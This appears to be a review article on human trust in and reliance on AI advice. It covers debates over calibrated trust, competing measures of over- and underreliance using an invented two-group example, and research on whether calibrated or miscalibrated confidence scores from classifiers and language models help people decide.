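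Jacovi and colleagues would not attribute good or bad intentions to the assistant, because they hold that AI has no real intent. In their view, the developer's intentions are reflected in which contracts the model can keep. They would say the shopping assistant keeps a contract to describe products correctly but breaks one to recommend what suits the user best. They regard trust in the developer as trust between people, which their causal definition of warranted trust doesn't cover.

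This answers much of the objection, since a contract can cover honesty, privacy or fairness as well as accuracy. Researchers can check some of these contracts directly, such as by testing whether a model performs equally well for people of different races. But users rarely list the contracts they care about, and they can't inspect most systems. Toreini and colleagues (2020) suggest that people deal with this by judging the ability and benevolence of the organisation that developed the system. A belief that the developer means well also covers problems the user hasn't thought of, so a study that leaves out this belief could miss much of what people base their trust on.

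Both sides have a measurement problem. Mehrotra and colleagues want researchers to study integrity and benevolence, but they also ask what integrity would mean for a machine. Contracts can be just as hard to define precisely. Jacovi and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy all the formal measures of fairness, so a model with a contract to be fair might keep it by one measure and break it by another.

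### Should calibration be the goal?

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See made appropriate trust a goal for designers, but Lee has since questioned whether it should be the goal. Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that research on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, as well as results for the whole system, such as cooperation and the ability to recover from problems. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which automation responds to the people who work with it.

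For example, a ward manager with calibrated trust in her hospital's scheduling software might know that 15% of its rotas are unworkable and check them all. More responsive software would let her explain that two nurses can't share a night shift, revise the rota, and prompt her about similar conflicts in future. Her trust would depend on how the software responded to her needs as well as how often its first attempt worked.

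Mehrotra and colleagues sympathise with this view but reply that designers would first have to study human values, social norms and conflicts, and build what they learn into AI systems. Responsiveness also doesn't remove the need for calibration, because the manager still has to judge whether the revised rota is good.

Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol make a different criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, from October 2026. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter. The hiker follows the advice, slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

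The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but taking the left path was not necessarily a good decision. Turning back, waiting for the fog to clear or calling someone with more experience might have been better. Benk and Sokol see following an AI as a form of delegation, which is only one of several ways to deal with uncertainty.

They argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which people know the options and what could happen. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or can't be known. Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind calibration that can fail there:

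- *Someone can tell whether the advice is correct.* A map can settle which path is shorter, but nobody can say in advance which one will avoid an injury.
- *The standard of correctness stays the same.* A person who asks an AI for career advice may come away wanting a different kind of career, so the conversation has changed the standard by which she would judge the advice.
- *The decision is already defined.* If the hiker considers only left or right, no amount of well-calibrated trust will bring up the option of turning back.

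One response is that calibration only needs a better mathematical definition. Guo and colleagues (2024) offer one based on statistical decision theory, which compares people's reliance with the best a rational decision-maker could achieve. Benk and Sokol object that this requires researchers to know how much each outcome is worth, so it works only once the problem has been settled. They also acknowledge a difficulty with their own proposal to judge decisions by the process behind them. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, however carefully the hiker had reasoned.

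They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but argue that it doesn't apply everywhere. Large-world problems also contain small-world questions. The hiker still needs to know whether the tool's distances are accurate, and someone choosing a career whether a chatbot's salary figures are right. Calibrated trust helps with those questions even if it can't settle the whole decision.

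Some researchers define appropriate reliance more loosely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a paper on language models, describes it as relying on advice when doing so is desirable or helpful, and not otherwise. This definition covers requests with no single correct answer, such as help with a difficult letter. But researchers must decide who judges what is helpful, and whether to ask users before the conversation, right after it, or once they have seen the consequences.

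## How is appropriate trust measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers who define appropriate trust differently also measure it differently, and two measures can rank interfaces differently even when both use the same answers from the same people. The measures disagree partly because what people say about a system doesn't always match what they do with it. The rest of the disagreement comes from which cases researchers count and what they divide that count by.

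### What people say and what they do

About 40% of the papers in Mehrotra and colleagues' review measured perceived trust, which people report themselves, usually in a questionnaire. About 26% measured demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from behaviour. About 20% measured both, and the rest did not measure users' trust.

The most common questionnaire in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey was the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and colleagues, which 16 studies used. Many questionnaires have items on a system's performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analysed these separately. Two teams did, one studying emotions such as hostility and the other studying attempts to repair trust. Both found different effects on each of the three, which an overall average can hide.

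Researchers who measure behaviour usually assume that people who rely on a system more often trust it more, but Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may rely on a system simply to save work. Someone who earns a flat fee for 50 judgments has a reason to accept advice she barely trusts. Higher stakes make this less likely, and Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that people with nothing at stake demonstrate trust at all. Of the user studies they reviewed, 78.3% included some kind of risk, but usually participants could only gain or lose points (45.7%) or earn a bonus (21.7%). Only one study used a task that was itself risky, taking apart vehicle batteries.

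Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Reported reliance correlated more weakly with use of the AI's explanations (0.26). Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, which makes sense if they were checking its answers themselves.

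A trust questionnaire can also fail to detect a change in behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw an explanation showing which words had influenced it. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time without explanations and 38.9% with them. Average trust on the questionnaire was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

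Mehrotra and colleagues recommend measuring trust by both people's ratings and their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis reply that combining the two doesn't necessarily predict reliance any better, since people may rate a system highly merely because it agrees with them. The choice of measure should probably depend on the question. Ratings are more direct evidence of an attitude, but a designer who wants to know whether people reject bad advice has to count how often they do.

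### Three ways to compare trust with capability

Whichever kind of trust they measure, researchers have to compare it with what the system can do. Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of doing this.

The most common way to measure appropriate trust is to compare people's trust in more and less reliable systems. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. If people trust the more reliable systems more, researchers conclude that their trust is calibrated. But this shows only that people rank the systems correctly, and they may still overtrust some or all of them.

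Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability across several levels of reliability. This shows how consistently the two move together, but not whether trust is at the right level. For example, someone might expect four systems to be right 90%, 92%, 94% and 96% of the time when they are actually right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The correlation is perfect, although this person overtrusts all four systems. Merritt and colleagues, who measured how strongly trust responds to changes in reliability, note that a strong response can be an overreaction.

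A third group of researchers work out the ideal behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images participants should hand over at each level of the aid's reliability. At a given level, for example, 18 might be too many and 10 too few. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers with a behavioural measure of this kind.

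Unlike the other two methods, this one shows whether people rely on a system too much or too little, and by how much. But it requires a task with a known best strategy, and the number of images people hand over to the aid doesn't show whether they chose the right ones. If the ideal number were 14, someone could hand over exactly 14 images and still keep the ones the aid would have handled best.

### Eight possible outcomes

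Researchers have to look at individual cases to find out whether people follow the right advice. In the two-step procedure, the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table below, simplified from Raees and Papangelis, shows what each pattern is called in the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

The last two columns contain an invented example. Groups A and B answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them.

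| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 3 | 12 |
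| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 27 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 8 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 2 | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 50 | 50 |

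Before seeing any advice, each group answers 60 questions correctly. Each group also gives the same answer as the AI on 60 questions (50 right and 10 wrong), and nobody changes those answers. The groups differ only on the 40 questions where they initially disagree with the AI. Group A switches to the AI's answer on 27 of the 30 questions where the AI is right, which corrects a mistake, and on 8 of the 10 where the AI is wrong, which replaces a correct answer. Group B switches on 18 of the 30 and 2 of the 10.

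Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 shared answers, which show little about reliance. They also think it matters ethically whether an AI led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. But if a new interface led people to recheck answers the AI had confirmed and correct some of the 10 shared errors, the researchers' measure would not show the improvement.

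### Different measures, different winners

The next table applies the main measures to the two groups.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final answers ÷ all cases | 79% | 76% |
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 95% | 80% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from it | 87.5% | 50% |
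| Overreliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 90% | 60% |
| Underreliance | Correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice | 3.75% | 15% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Group A does better on accuracy, underreliance and relative AI reliance, but Group B does better on overreliance and relative self-reliance. A team that measured only overreliance would choose B's interface, even though its users make more mistakes. This could easily happen, because only 8 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measure underreliance.

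The agreement rate doesn't show whether trust is appropriate either. Group B agrees with the AI 80% of the time, which matches the AI's accuracy, yet it follows 12 wrong answers and rejects 12 correct ones.

Neither group does as well as the AI alone, which gets 80 right. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance, so neither group's reliance is appropriate by their definition. People who accepted every piece of advice would be more accurate than either group, but their overreliance score would be 100%.

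Choosing between the groups also requires a judgment about which errors are worse. Wrong AI advice leads group A to abandon 8 correct answers and group B to abandon 2. Group A fails to benefit from correct advice 3 times and group B 12 times. A is better if these errors are equally bad. But an organisation should prefer B if it considers an error the AI introduced more than 1.5 times as bad as one the AI failed to prevent.

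Even measures with the same name can differ. In the table, group A's overreliance is 90%, because A follows 18 of the 20 wrong pieces of advice. If a researcher counts only the 10 cases where A started with the right answer, overreliance is 80%, because A switches to the wrong answer in 8 of them. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide those 8 harmful switches by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 20%. Readers can't compare overreliance between papers without checking what the researchers divided by.

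Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should be reported together, because anything that makes people follow an AI more, whether it is right or wrong, raises the first and lowers the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation.

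Schemmer and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in their hotel-review experiment, where relative AI reliance rose by about 9 points with explanations while relative self-reliance fell only from 71.9% to 69.5%. They argue that participants were not simply following the AI more, since that would have reduced relative self-reliance significantly. The evidence for this is weak because their test result is compatible with any change in relative self-reliance from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 10, so it may have fallen as much as relative AI reliance rose.

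Each rate uses only some of the answers, and Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) criticise both rates for this in *Under what influence*. In the invented example, only 10 of the 100 cases count towards relative self-reliance. If a participant answered 20 questions of the same kind, only about 2 would count, and if exactly 2 did, her score could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Researchers can also report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance, but participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

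### How much does the AI change people's decisions?

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, who introduced the dominance view, call the harmful part of an AI's influence "automation bias". To measure influence, researchers need to know how people would have answered without the AI.

Groups A and B already agree with the AI on 60% of questions before they see its advice. Group B's agreement then rises by 20 points, to 80%, so most of its agreement does not come from the advice. Group A's rises by 35 points. Campagner and colleagues make a similar comparison with their influence index, but use measures of inter-rater reliability instead of percentages. They applied it to four sets of medical decisions, with more than 15,000 decisions by 330 practitioners. Clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but the highest influence index was only 0.27, for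 X-rays.

They also measure whether the influence is good or bad. One measure, dominance orientation, is the number of helpful changes of mind minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the total number of changes. Group A makes 27 helpful changes and 8 harmful ones, for a score of 0.54. Group B makes 18 helpful changes and 2 harmful ones, for a score of 0.80. The AI changes minds less often in Group B, but a larger share of those changes are helpful.

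Campagner and colleagues measure automation bias with an odds ratio. They calculate the odds that a case is one where wrong advice overturned a correct answer, and divide them by the odds that it is one where the person kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. A score above 1 means people gave in to wrong advice more often than they resisted it. Group A scores (8/92) ÷ (2/98), or about 4.3, and group B scores about 0.23.

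A corresponding ratio for self-anchoring compares cases where people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with cases where they switched. It reached 6.94 in the study of MRI scans, where clinicians often ignored advice that would have corrected them. A hospital tracking only agreement could easily miss this, because much of the agreement would come from cases where clinicians were already right.

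### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. For example, Group A scores 79% where the AI alone scores 80%, which suggests that the group should follow the AI more. But 18 of its 21 errors come from following wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

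Guo and colleagues distinguish how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it from whether they follow it in the right cases. They compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the person's answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to lead to a good outcome.

Their method takes four steps:

1. *Find the baseline.* This is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better. In the example it is 80.
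2. *Find the benchmark.* This is the rational decision-maker's score. If the details of each case reveal which answer is right, she gets 90, because only the 10 shared errors remain.
3. *Fix the reliance level.* Group A follows the AI in 35 of the 40 disagreements. A rational decision-maker who also had to follow it 35 times would choose all 30 cases where it is right and 5 where it is wrong, for a score of 85. Group B follows the AI 20 times. With that limit, she would follow only correct advice and keep all 10 of her own correct answers, but would miss 10 chances to improve, for a score of 80.
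4. *Divide the loss.* The gap between the benchmark and the score from step 3 is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the score from step 3 and the group's actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (ideal: 75%) | 87.5% | 50% |
| Benchmark | 90 | 90 |
| Best score at the group's reliance level | 85 | 80 |
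| Actual score | 79 | 76 |
| Reliance loss | 5 | 10 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 4 |

Group A follows the AI too often. Group B is better at choosing when to follow the AI, but loses more overall because it follows it too rarely. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 10 points here. This gives a total loss of 1.1 for A and 1.4 for B. A total above 1 means people did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

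This division can help designers choose a remedy. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how accurate an AI is may need to see its test results. People who know its accuracy but still rely on it in the wrong cases may need better information about each case, or a stronger incentive to use the information they have.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance covers following good advice but not rejecting bad advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but the framework as a whole does detect the problem. Someone could reach the ideal reliance level of 75% by following 20 of the 30 correct pieces of advice and all 10 wrong ones. However, they would score only 70, and the method would record a discrimination loss of 20 points.

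The benchmark is harder to defend, because researchers have to estimate what people could have known. If nothing about the 40 disagreements showed when the AI was wrong, the best strategy would be to follow the AI every time, and someone who followed it 87.5% of the time would be relying on it too little, not too much. When every case is different, Guo and colleagues estimate a range for the benchmark. They get the upper limit by treating each outcome as if it could have been known in advance, and the lower limit by grouping similar cases and working out the best choice for each group.

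Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on law-school admission questions and suspected that explanations did not help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less would not have helped much.

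In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational decision-maker who had the AI's answers would have gained little from also seeing theirs, so almost no interface could have made people and AI together much better than the AI alone. Researchers could use the framework to discover this from a small pilot before recruiting the remaining participants.

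### Estimates, probabilities and open questions

Most of these measures are designed for answers that are either right or wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If a buyer first values a flat at $300,000, sees an AI's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. But the weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice helped. If the flat is worth $310,000, moving towards the AI's estimate increased her error from $10,000 to $40,000.

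Asking people for probabilities can reveal changes in judgment that yes-or-no answers miss. Someone who thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of being arrested again may raise her estimate to 45% after seeing the AI's estimate, but still answer "no". Fogliato and colleagues asked people for both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and found no uniform relation between the two. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did better with probabilities than with yes-or-no predictions, so a study that recorded only yes or no would have underestimated what people could do with the advice.

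When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out these cases. Correct advice can also come with a faulty explanation, so Morrison and colleagues extended the appropriateness view to include whether the explanation is correct.

Chatbots' answers are often even harder to grade. Raees and Papangelis note that an output can be partly correct and more useful to some users than to others. If a tenant asks about a dispute with her landlord, a researcher can check the chatbot's claims about the law more easily than its advice on whether to confront him.

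*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies which AI advisors people choose for personal and moral advice when the advisors' recommendations and reasoning match their own views in different ways. These choices measure reliance without requiring a correct answer, but they can't show that the reliance is appropriate, since people may choose an advisor because it agrees with them.

### Trust that changes over time

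An average also doesn't show how people's trust changes over time. Group B follows 12 of the 20 wrong pieces of advice, so its overreliance is 60% regardless of when it followed them. If it followed 9 of the first 10 and 3 of the last 10, its members were probably learning to spot the AI's errors. If it followed 3 of the first 10 and 9 of the last 10, they may have stopped checking.

Mehrotra and colleagues found that 63% of the user studies they reviewed measured trust more than once, and about a third measured it once. Some driving studies tracked it continuously through drivers' behaviour. But Raees and Papangelis found that most studies of appropriate reliance treat each decision separately, and they call for more research on how reliance develops.

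Researchers can separate the effects of past experience and current reliability on trust by varying how a system's reliability changes. Pop and colleagues (2015) gave one group a system whose reliability fell from 100% to 80%, another a system that improved from 60% to 80%, and a third a system that stayed at 80%. All three groups ended at 80%, so any difference in trust at that point would come from their earlier experience.

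Repeated measurements are essential if the system is meant to respond to changes in the user's trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether an AI should offer supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, instead of every time, so a questionnaire at the end would come too late. Kaniarasu and colleagues let people working with a robot press buttons whenever their trust changed. Other researchers ask a single question several times during the task, which interrupts people less than a full questionnaire but measures trust less reliably.

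## Do confidence scores help people decide when to follow an AI?

Groups A and B lost accuracy partly because they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to follow. Designers add confidence scores to help users decide, but the scores help only if they distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the user has a better alternative to the AI's answer when a score is low.

### Where the number comes from

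A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as "will repay" and "will default". Most classifiers compute a probability for each label, and the confidence score is the highest of these probabilities.

A language model writes free text, so researchers have to construct a score. They have three main ways of doing this:

- *Token probabilities.* A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D for multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the letters had probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the score for A would be 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was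 true or false and compared the probabilities of those two words.
- *Stated confidence.* The researcher asks the model for a number. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requests a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means almost no chance of being correct and 100 means total certainty.
- *Agreement across repeated answers.* The researcher asks the same question many times. If 7 out of 10 answers give the same year for a battle, the score is 70%. When the answers are measurements that rarely match exactly, *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) uses the share that fall within a narrow range.

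These methods can give different scores for the same answer, and all of them can be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times it is asked, its agreement score is 100%. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was less accurate than scores from token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that scores are inflated when an answer is presented as the model's own rather than the user's. It therefore recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a score.

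### Checking the scores

Researchers check calibration by sorting answers into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with its accuracy. The table shows this comparison for an invented model that answered 200 questions.

| Score | Answers | Average score | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 20 | 55% | 10 | 50% | 5 points |
| 60–69% | 20 | 65% | 12 | 60% | 5 points |
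| 70–79% | 40 | 75% | 28 | 70% | 5 points |
| 80–89% | 40 | 85% | 30 | 75% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 80 | 95% | 64 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

(20 × 5 + 20 × 5 + 40 × 5 + 40 × 10 + 80 × 15) ÷ 200 = 10 percentage points

A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0. This model is overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident in the highest-confidence bin, where users have the least reason to check its answers.

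Developers can often correct a model's calibration after training. One method, isotonic regression, uses past results to replace each score with the accuracy the model achieved at about that level, without reversing the order of any scores. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, applied it to a neural network that forecast rain. The calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

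Besides being calibrated, useful confidence scores need to discriminate, meaning that correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone decide which answers to follow. Researchers measure discrimination as the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

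According to Yona and colleagues, language models usually reach a discrimination between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with discrimination of 0.71 that was wrong on 25% of questions. To cut the error rate to 5% by discarding low-scoring answers, they had to discard 52% of the correct answers. With discrimination of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Recalibration can't prevent this loss, because it keeps the answers in essentially the same order.

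### Better trust, but no better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether well-calibrated confidence scores help people. In the study, 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. For each fact, they also saw how common high incomes were among people who shared it. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more, with a small bonus for each correct answer and a penalty for each error.

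The experiment used the two-step procedure, and participants had to choose either their own answer or the AI's as the final one. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model was right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction or had to decide whether to delegate without seeing it. For some participants, the AI did not use marital status, otherwise its most important input, and the researchers told them so.

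Participants who saw confidence scores chose the AI's answer more often when its score was above 80%, while those who didn't see them chose it about equally often regardless of the score. The scores improved trust calibration, even among participants who couldn't see the AI's answer, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of final answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI and the participants found the same cases hard. The AI was right on 75% of cases, and participants were right on 65% before they saw its advice. The gap was smaller when the AI's confidence score was low, but participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level.

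Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 high-confidence cases and 55 of 100 low-confidence cases, while a person working alone is right in 75 of the first group and 55 of the second. If she follows the AI when its confidence is high and her own judgment when it is low, she gets 95 + 55 = 150 right, the same as if she followed the AI every time. If she knew something the AI didn't and could get 70 of the low-confidence cases right, she would get 165.

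She could also gain by knowing which of her own answers to trust. Suppose she recognises 20 of the low-confidence cases as a type she knows well. She gets 15 of those right and 40 of the other 80, which is still 55 in total. If the AI is right 55% of the time on both groups, she would get 15 + 44 = 59 right by keeping her own answers on the 20 and following the AI on the 80.

Zhang and colleagues gave some participants a fact the AI didn't have, marital status. But withholding it lowered the AI's accuracy on a general test only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. With only nine people in each of its eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

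### How much could good scores add?

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate what someone could gain by using an AI's confidence scores perfectly. In their model, a person follows the AI whenever its score means it is more likely to be right than she is.

Suppose she is right 70% of the time. By their formula, she would reach about 81% with an AI that is 70% accurate and has discrimination of 0.85, but only about 76% with an AI that is 75% accurate and has discrimination of 0.60. The less accurate AI helps her more because its scores better show when to ignore it. But if she were almost never right herself, the scores would be useless to her, because she should follow the AI whatever its score.

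Li and Steyvers asked 110 people to pick the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy varied between participants, as did how well its confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Scores that distinguished them better led to better decisions.

The formula probably gives too high an estimate for many real tasks, because it assumes that people are as accurate on the AI's low-confidence cases as on the rest. That was not true in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A designer could check this assumption before adding scores to a product by asking a few users to answer the low-confidence cases without help.

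### What happens when the scores are wrong?

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants followed the two-step procedure, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 10 of the 20. In a pilot study, people had solved about 26% of the puzzles without help.

Each suggestion had a label that described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers used words because people disagree about whether a figure such as 75% counts as high. The label fitted the suggestion on 8 puzzles, with high confidence for a correct answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was misleading on 7 puzzles and in the middle on the other 5. Nobody told participants that some labels were misleading.

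| | Fitting labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness, rated from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Automation bias is the odds ratio described earlier for giving in to wrong advice, and conservatism bias is the one for resisting correct advice. A value above 1 means the harmful response is more common. A high-confidence label on wrong advice made people more likely to give up a correct answer, but they still usually kept it. Conservatism bias rose to 6.29 when correct advice had a low-confidence label, so underconfident labels had the larger effect. This may be partly because participants solved few puzzles alone, which left them with many wrong answers to correct and few right ones to lose.

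Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 vs. 1.87). This difference was much larger than the one between fitting and misleading labels, so the AI's apparent confidence affected their opinion of it more than whether that confidence was justified.

The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence about calibration in the usual sense. Fregosi and colleagues classified each answer separately, whereas calibration is a property of many answers together. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it scores at 80%, but they would count each of these confident errors as miscalibrated. The fitting and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, and no group worked without labels, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than no labels.

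Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibration in the usual sense. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score differed between groups, at 60%, 70% or 80%.

Participants followed the AI's advice 57% of the time when its confidence scores were calibrated, 70% when they were too high and 40% when they were too low. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points when the scores were calibrated, but by only 7.2 points when they were too high and 6.5 when they were too low. Only 26% of participants recognised that the scores were too high, and only 29% recognised that they were too low.

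In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during ten practice cases. About three quarters of participants then recognised the miscalibrated scores, but their decisions did not improve significantly. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. Their average trust rating for its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

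Warning users that scores are too high doesn't show them how much to subtract. In this experiment the warning may even have misled them, because it described an AI that was right 70% of the time when its score was 90%, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A designer who knows the size of the error would do better to correct the scores than to warn users.

### People's own confidence moves towards the AI's

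To use a confidence score well, a person has to compare it with her own chance of being right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that seeing the AI's confidence can make this comparison harder. They asked 270 people to make 120 income predictions each: 40 alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. Participants rated their confidence in each of their own answers, and in the middle stage they did so before seeing the AI's answer.

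The AI was 80% accurate and its average confidence score was 80.4%, so its overall confidence was about right. Participants were 64% accurate. During the middle stage, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was removed, but their accuracy did not change. Their confidence shifted less when they were told immediately whether their answers were right.

Moving towards the AI's level of confidence made most participants more overconfident. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. Among participants who used the AI as an advisor, those whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions.

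No group did the task without seeing the AI's scores, so practice could account for some of the change. But some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. If the effect is real, even accurate scores can make people worse at judging themselves. Feedback on their own answers might help, since it would give them something other than the AI's score to judge themselves by.

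### Should designers show the honest number?

People don't always treat probabilities at face value. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people make risky choices, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Nizri and colleagues use a standard version of this curve:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here, p is the probability a person sees and w(p) is the weight they give it. With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans in an earlier survey, people treat 90% as if it were about 79%, and 10% as about 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore applied an approximate inverse of the curve to calibrated scores. This makes high probabilities look higher than they are and low ones look lower, so that people will give them roughly the right weight.

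The study tested this on two tasks. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay. Participants saw the original scores, calibrated scores, a transformed version of either, or transformed scores paired with random outcomes.

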